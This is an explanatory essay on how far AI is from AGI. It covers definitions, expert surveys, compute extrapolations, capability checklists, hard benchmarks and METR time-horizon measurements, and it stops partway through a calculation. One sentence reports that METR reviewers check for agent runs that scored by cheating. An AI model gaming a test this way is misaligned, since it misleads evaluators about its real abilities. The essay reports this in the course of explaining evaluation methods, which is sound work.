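# How much progress remains before AGI, and what it would mean for the world to change beyond recognition

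## What does it mean to ask how much progress is left before AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, rather than at a single skill such as chess or translation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how the idea went within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Researchers, investors and governments now want to know when AGI will arrive, and forecasters usually answer with a year.

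A forecast of the year AGI will arrive combines an estimate of how much capability machines still lack with an estimate of how fast they are gaining it. Two forecasters who both say 2040 may disagree on both estimates. The first may think that today's systems lack only a few skills but will gain them slowly. The second may think that most of the progress is still to come and that it will speed up once AI systems do AI research themselves. If someone showed that current systems lack a basic ability nobody had noticed, the first forecaster would have to reconsider, while the second might not. A collapse in investment would probably matter more to the second, who expects progress to speed up.

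Arguments against early dates divide in the same way. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, sets out what its author considers the strongest case against AGI by 2030. On this view, AI will probably become superhuman at clearly defined tasks, including much of mathematics and coding, but will stay poor at long, vague, context-heavy work, because such work has no quickly checkable answers to train on. One can then argue either that progress on messy work will be slower, or that AI is starting from so weak a position that four more years of progress will not be enough. Both arguments put AGI after 2030, but testing the first requires repeated measurements over time, while the second depends on how good the systems are now.

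### Where the finishing line stands

How much progress is left depends on what counts as AGI, and forecasters define it differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes several levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his date for AGI shifts by that much depending on the definition. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use the lower threshold of median human level on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are superhuman in some respects but fall short on generality.

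A much more demanding definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with human performance in 2025; otherwise the bar would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no cost limit.

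The longest-running surveys of AI researchers use two other targets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For both, the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

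In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' date for full automation fell more than sixty years after their date for HLMI. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the gap was still 56 years in the latest round, with answers from December 2024. On paper the two events are nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

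Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the questions on occupations, respondents are first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may answer about adoption despite being told not to.

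That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field published by the think tank RAND, which language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a requirement that the survey's wording rules out. It also defines HLMI as doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an older and much less demanding definition of the term than doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader who takes the date from one source and the definition from the other will misjudge what the respondents forecast.

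AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the HLMI forecasts, which give earlier dates, have circulated far more widely than those for the other survey target. It merges both sets of answers into a single estimate. This removes the temptation to pick whichever date suits an argument, but it can't show what the respondents had in mind.

The definitions also can't be ranked from easy to hard, because one can be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition of AGI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, this makes the definition too strict for anyone interested in remote work or scientific research, since robotics lags behind. The definition is also too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to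 do most remote jobs.

### What to measure the distance in

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, nobody has a way to measure all the progress needed to reach it. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, Legg calls measuring progress towards AGI a hard question. He points out that one can build a test around a specific ability, but AGI is by definition about generality. Researchers therefore measure what they can and hope that it tracks progress towards AGI.

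Some measures of progress count what goes into a model. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can increase it by spending more money or buying better chips. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in the methods, measured by how much less compute they need to reach the same performance. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the calculations, algorithms have improved threefold. *Effective compute* multiplies training compute by algorithmic progress. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from algorithms to get 11.25. They round this down to ten to be deliberately cautious,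 and warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds.

A *time horizon* measures a model's output by the length of task it can complete. Testers record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The chosen rate matters a lot: 80,000 Hours puts the best current systems above 16 hours at 50% but at only about three hours at 80%. No particular time horizon is defined as AGI. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model able to do yearlong coding tasks would be close but not quite there, which is a judgement about how far coding skill carries over to messier work.

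The choice of unit can change the answer more than any dispute about the facts. Suppose that a field has been at work for 20 years and stands 5% of the way to its goal. If it has moved at a steady pace, it gains a quarter of a percentage point a year, and the other 95 points will take 380 years. Now suppose instead that the fraction done doubles every four years. The field will reach 10% in four years, 20% in eight, 40% in twelve and 80% in sixteen, and it will finish after about 17:

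$$4 \times \log_2\left(\frac{100\%}{5\%}\right) \approx 17.3 \text{ years}$$

Both fields are at 5% today, so we can't tell them apart from today's figures alone. We could with an earlier measurement, because ten years ago the steady field was at 2.5% and the doubling field was at just under 1%. The doubling field also covers the second half of the distance in its last four years, so it looks hopelessly far from its goal for most of its history.

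If the goal were twice as far away, the field would be only 2.5% of the way there. The steady field would then need 780 years to reach it, while the doubling field would need one more doubling, or four years more than before. The definition of the goal therefore matters fairly little to a forecast based on doublings, but it largely determines one based on steady progress.

Real AI progress fits neither pattern cleanly. According to 80,000 Hours, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tests, so results have risen roughly linearly while compute has grown exponentially. Over the same period, the time horizons of the same systems have doubled repeatedly, so the pattern depends on the scale used. Genewein and colleagues treat the relationship between effective compute and capability as the central uncertainty about the next decade. If each new step in capability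 requires multiplying effective compute, progress will be slow even while compute grows exponentially. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially too. They think either could be true, or anything in between, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could make growth faster than in both cases.

Forecasters summarize all of this as a *median forecast*, the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. The range around that year can be wide. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median is 2034, but he gives a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2027 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2045.

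A group forecast combines many such ranges. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would name.

Some medians are also conditional. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. A person who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% rather than 50%.

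### Why the date does not settle the change

Even if everyone agreed on the year AGI would arrive, they could still expect quite different worlds to follow. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it widely in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

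It is unclear how long each stage will take to follow the one before. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A capable enough AI system might also help companies install it. Electrification shows that long delays can happen, but it is weak evidence that the delay with AI will be long.

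Alexander estimates these delays separately. Starting from when AI can first do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives even odds that it will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years, and even odds that it will be smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within four. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman systems exist before human-level ones have finished spreading. Another forecaster could accept his 2034 estimate but expect a slower spread and no leap past human ability, and so expect the world of 2050 to look much more familiar. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

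Large changes might also come without AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade if the trend held. Almost anyone could then afford today's most expensive AI work, even if the best systems never improved again.

The subject therefore divides into three questions. How far are today's systems from AGI, and on what scale can anyone measure that distance? How fast is the gap closing, and can that pace last? How different would the world be after AGI?

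## How far do researchers think the field has come?

The figure in the example above, 5% in 20 years, is close to what many AI researchers have said about their own fields. The economist Robin Hanson turned such answers into a forecast in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). He asked people who had spent 20 years in a subfield of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, then assumed the rest would go at the same pace. The method is appealing because researchers describe something they have watched happen instead of guessing a date.

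Hanson had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. He guessed 5–10% for the probability-related areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because with hindsight one can always pick out areas that happened to do well.

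The last column below works out the year in which each subfield would reach human level at a steady pace.

| Expert and year of answer | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
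| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | under 0.5% | after 5990 |

Two experts also said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey many rules at once) had already reached or passed human level 20 years before they answered.

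AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 respondents and calculates a median of 372 years from 2020. (HLAI stands for human-level AI.) An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly this number:

$$\frac{20}{0.05} - 20 - 8 = 372 \text{ years}$$

The first term is the total number of years needed to reach human-level AI. The other two subtract the 20 years of progress already made and the eight years between 2012 and 2020. The calculation counts AI as human-level once the median subfield reaches that level. This could be wrong in either direction, because human-level performance in a few subfields might be enough, or AGI might depend on a subfield that doesn't exist yet.

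Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of expert surveys pointed out that Hanson's sample was weak, since it consisted of fifteen people the economist happened to meet. Their answers also conflicted with other evidence from the time, because researchers who were asked directly for a date tended to say 30 or 40 years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that Hanson might have happened to ask people in slow subfields, or researchers who are hard to impress.

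The experts' remarks about acceleration have held up better than their percentages. Of the nine who commented on the pace of progress, four thought it was speeding up, three thought it was steady, and two thought it was slowing. The four who saw acceleration all answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had begun only in the previous few years. The introduction to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one report of acceleration, but the table below it now lists all four.

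### The same question in 2016

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a version of this question in its 2016 survey. Respondents first said which area of AI they had worked in longest, and for how many years. They were then asked to consider the progress needed to get from where the area was when they started to the point at which software could do the tasks it studies about as well as people can. They estimated what fraction of that progress had been made so far.

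Of 111 answers, AI Impacts used 107, leaving out those who said that their area had already reached human level. For someone who had worked *n* years in an area and thought it had covered a fraction *f* of the distance, the time remaining from 2020 is:

$$\frac{n}{f} - n - 4 \text{ years}$$

The median was 36 years, which gives 2056. This is a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. The result depended heavily on how long respondents had been in the field. Answers from the 69 with less than ten years' experience implied a median of 24 years, compared with 86 for the 38 with ten years or more and 142 for the eight with at least 20. The last group was so small that one or two different answers could have moved its median by decades.

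AI Impacts suggests two reasons for the gap. Most of the progress may have come recently, so newcomers would have seen only the fast years, while veterans averaged them with the slow ones. Or newcomers may overrate the advances they have seen.

The first explanation can produce a large gap even if everyone judges correctly. Suppose a field is 20% of the way to human level and this share doubles every five years. A researcher who joined 20 years ago has seen it rise from about 1% to 20% and, extending that trend in a straight line, would expect human level in another 85 years. A colleague who joined five years ago has seen it rise from 10% to 20% and would expect it in 40 years. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in about 12 years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating.

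Alternatively, people may give much the same percentage however long they have worked in the field. If everyone had answered 15%, the implied figure would be 24 years for a researcher with five years' experience, 81 for one with 15 years, and 138 for one with 25. These are close to the three medians in the survey. Rapid acceleration could produce this pattern, since nearly all the progress would then fall within everyone's career. The pattern could also appear if respondents had no clear idea of the distance and chose a modest-sounding number, and the medians don't show which happened.

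There are other signs that the answers were rough. People who named a broad area such as machine learning implied a median of 32 years, while those who named a narrow one such as robotics implied 44. One would expect the reverse, because human-level machine learning in general should include human-level performance in each part. (The two groups also add up to 139 people, more than the 107 answers used, so this comparison deserves little weight.)

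When the same survey asked directly for the year by which HLMI was 50% likely, the median answer was 40 years from 2016, again 2056. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because respondents who see progress accelerating should name an earlier date than a steady pace implies. Other versions of the direct question also gave less consistent answers.

### How much compute would 372 more years bring?

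Critics of Hanson's estimate have tried to reduce it to absurdity by looking at what went into the 20 years he asked about. The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold over that time. If progress is to continue at the same pace for the same reasons, compute has to keep growing too. There are 18.6 periods of 20 years in 372 years, so the total increase would be:

$$1000^{372/20} = 1000^{18.6} \approx 10^{56}$$

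A more careful version separates the price of computing from the money available to buy it. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, the same money buys about 10^48 times as much computing after 372 years. If the money available grows with world output, at 3.5% a year, it multiplies by roughly 10^5 over the same period. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the largest training run in 2392 would use around 10^76 FLOP.

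That is far more computation than the whole of evolution used to produce human brains. It also exceeds what ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has reached the Earth, since erasing each bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The critics conclude that human-level AI can't require nearly this much compute. If the experts were right about the past 20 years, progress must speed up as compute grows, with much of the distance covered in the last few steps. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours, but few people would say they are 90% of the way to human ability.

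One reply is that compute may not be the bottleneck, because researchers might not know how to build AGI even with unlimited computing power. The figure of 10^56 would then describe what else happens while people wait for the right ideas, rather than what AGI needs.

This reply would make the forecast less absurd but leave it with little support. It depends on useful ideas continuing to arrive at the 1992–2012 rate, although most respondents in the larger 2016 sample thought progress was already speeding up. It would also be hard for Hanson to use, because he has argued elsewhere that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting researchers test ideas that were previously too expensive to try.

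The argument from absurdity is incomplete, because showing that compute can't grow by a factor of 10^56 doesn't show that AGI will arrive early. Progress might instead stall when compute stops growing, in which case 372 years would be too short. The comparison with evolution counts against this conclusion, since evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation. But that comparison isn't conclusive either, because beings who wonder how intelligence arose will always find that it arose on their planet, however unlikely that was. The critics think this effect is too small to hide a vast extra difficulty in producing intelligence, partly because several useful abilities evolved more than once.

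The argument counts strongly against 372 years, somewhat less against the veterans' 2016 answer of 142 years, and hardly at all against the overall 2016 median of 36. On the same assumptions, 142 years would end with a training run of about 10^43 FLOP, which is roughly the scale of evolution and still implausibly high. The 36-year median would need only about 10^28 FLOP, some 100,000 times as much as GPT-3.

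### What has happened since

None of the implied dates has passed, so a forecast of 2392 can't yet be called wrong, but the steady pace behind it can be checked against each field's progress so far. At that pace, Cardie's estimate of 20% for language processing by 2013 would have grown to 33% by 2026, and Kautz's 10% for language by 2016 would have grown to 15%.

Either number is hard to reconcile with what language systems now do. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and found that only 7.9% described something important in the video. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI now says its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This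 is the company's own account, people still direct the work, and agents rarely do the high-level planning. Even so, such systems would be surprising from a field only a third of the way to human level.

Progress may depend on compute rather than time. Suppose each thousandfold increase in compute brings a typical subfield 5% closer to human level. At the fourfold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours estimates, a thousandfold increase takes five years instead of 20, so the remaining 95% would take 95 years instead of 380. But at that rate, a typical subfield would have gained only about 14 percentage points between 2012 and 2026. That may be believable for robotic grasping but looks far too low for language, so the 5% rate is probably wrong there even after allowing for faster growth in compute.

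The experts did better at ranking the fields. They gave language one of the highest shares and robotics some of the lowest, and robotics still lags. They may therefore have known something about which problems were hard, even though the dates extrapolated from their answers were of little use. The rule of judging fields by their old definitions protects against hindsight, but it may also have hidden part of what was coming. It leaves no place for a single model that writes, translates, programs and answers questions, because no such subfield existed in 1992.

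People still make estimates of this kind, but the fractions are now much larger. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told TIME that the company had covered about 80% of the path to AGI. As Infobae notes, this is an internal estimate, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. It also can't be turned into a date without knowing where the path began. At a steady pace, the remaining 20% would take under three years if the path began with OpenAI's founding in 2015, but more than 17 if it began in 1956, when AI research got its name. OpenAI also benefits if investors believe the goal is close.

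### Is a fundamental breakthrough still needed?

The field may have made most of the progress needed for AGI, yet present methods may still be unable to achieve the rest. Two recent surveys are relevant here, but their questions differed.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up large language models alone would not produce human-level AI. The survey question is broader than LeCun's remark because it covers all current AI approaches, not just language models.

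The 76% figure probably overstates how many researchers think a fundamentally new idea is needed. Scaling up means using more of what already exists, and someone could expect that to fail but still think ordinary yearly improvements in algorithms will be enough. The survey item doesn't let respondents express that view.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. About 20% of respondents were students, and 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, against 19% in corporate research, so the people building the largest models were probably a small minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, with 55% choosing reasoning, 31% embodied AI and, according to the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 36% public perceptions of AI. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% comes from between about 150 and 260 people who were interested enough in the topic to answer. This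 is decent evidence that doubts about scaling were common among academics in early 2025, but not enough to give a precise figure for the whole field.

Executives at the leading companies disagree with those academics. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview, Brockman said the debate over how far text models can go is settled and that "it is going to go to AGI." He has seen unreleased models that most academics have not, but he also has to raise money for his company, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic.

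In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked more directly whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. It surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results, reports that 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was required, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

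Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, so the true share could be a clear majority or a minority. Playtech gives no response rate and does not reproduce the question, so readers can't tell how strongly "fundamental" was worded or who declined to answer. The latest AI Impacts survey analysed 1,580 answers, and Portfolio reports that even this sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The fall from 76% in the AAAI survey to 52.4% in the Cybernews survey is not evidence that researchers changed their minds, because both the questions and the samples differed.

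The Cybernews answers show that respondents who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't always think it is far off. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. That makes 68 people, and 54 respondents said a breakthrough was needed, so at least 19 must be in both groups. Unless they were confused about the questions, they think the breakthrough is only a few years away.

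## How far from human level do tests put today's systems?

Researchers rely on memory and impressions when they estimate how far their field has come. Tests give firmer numbers, but these depend on what the tester chose to measure. People have tried to measure the distance to human level with a checklist of abilities, sets of very hard problems, and the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### A checklist of human abilities

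*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists the abilities that make up human intelligence and checks how many of them a machine has. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else.

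Their checklist comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The checklist has ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and splits them into narrower ones with sample questions. One question checks whether the model invents an answer when asked for Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened. Another asks about the plot of a film that the tester showed the model the previous weekend.

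| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

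The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and the score would reach 100% in early 2029. But 23 of those 43 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4. For the total to keep rising at the same pace, these abilities would have to start improving as soon as mathematics and reading reach their maximum scores.

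The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and asks whether anyone would call it generally intelligent. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total instead of 10%, and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the score for each ability because a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would still be badly impaired.

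The full 100 points require mastery of every ability on the list, which many well-educated people would probably lack, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% as capable as an ordinary graduate. People grade the answers by hand, and two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, credits the checklist with fixing its abilities in advance, so nobody can drop awkward ones after seeing the results. But it points out that the checklist measures coverage of many domains, not whether a system's skills carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

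### Very hard problems

The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old, and the best models have since become much better at some hard tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When the set came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version that September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

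ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, requires no advanced knowledge. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

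On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. For the higher score, the foundation used a harness with OpenAI-designed features for managing which information the model can see as it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. That score is probably the better measure of what the model can do alone, but a company using the model for work can choose any software it likes.

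A saturated test shows that models have mastered the kind of problem it contains, but human level can be anywhere on its scale. Most well-educated adults would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so models passed them long before the test was saturated. The checklist covers mathematics only up to calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks for it, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% would add nothing to the checklist total.

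Developers can also train for the skills that tests measure. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and hard benchmarks also need checkable answers. Scores may therefore rise fastest on the work that is easiest to test. Hendrycks and colleagues add that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the test, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions.

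### How long a task can a model complete?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluation nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or uses an estimate where it has no good measurements. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it scored by cheating.

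METR next fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. One can write it as:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length, measured by the time a person needs to complete it, *h* is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* determines how sharply success falls with each doubling of length. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

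At its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds about half the time on average, but its chances vary widely from task to task. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimated horizon for GPT-5, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives that model's 80% horizon as only 70 minutes. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled between the two models while the 80% horizon hardly changed, though the uncertainty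 is large enough that the difference may be due to chance.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is an arbitrary and low bar, and that unreliability is the main problem with these systems. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success shortens its horizon to about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at much the same rate as the others, but hasn't measured this.

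Very long horizons are also hard to measure. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to limit the estimate from above. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

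METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used them in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The warning about 16 hours applies to the older tasks, but the new figure depends on hard-to-check estimates of how long people would need for very long tasks.

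### Test tasks and real work

A working week of test tasks may be much easier than a week in a job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. Much of the first complaint comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. Computers score the results, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks punish a mistake severely. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

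The complaint about the sample matters less for the distance to AGI than it might seem. If METR's contractors took twice as long as a better sample would have, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be. Correcting the error would add one doubling to the remaining distance, or a few months at recent rates. The error would matter more if it grew with task length.

Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In METR's tests, a model from that period succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person around 40 hours.

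In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that test-based charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible assignments. His estimate on METR's scale is 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of that gap comes from how people were timed, because METR's contractors start without knowing the project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to about three times.

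Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly. OpenAI's success rates suggest that this is true of the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon. If we fit a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each month, and treat all the tasks in each range as having the middle length, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That means it doubles every five months, which is not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

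This calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each curve, and the 80% figures lie well below the lengths in OpenAI's data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them. Still, the result fits the change from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, when models began to complete longer tasks some of the time but did not become much more dependable on short ones.

### The remaining distance in doublings

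A horizon becomes a distance once someone decides how long a horizon AGI requires. One working year, or about 2,000 hours, is a common choice. From 16 hours, the number of doublings is:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{16}\right) \approx 7.0$$

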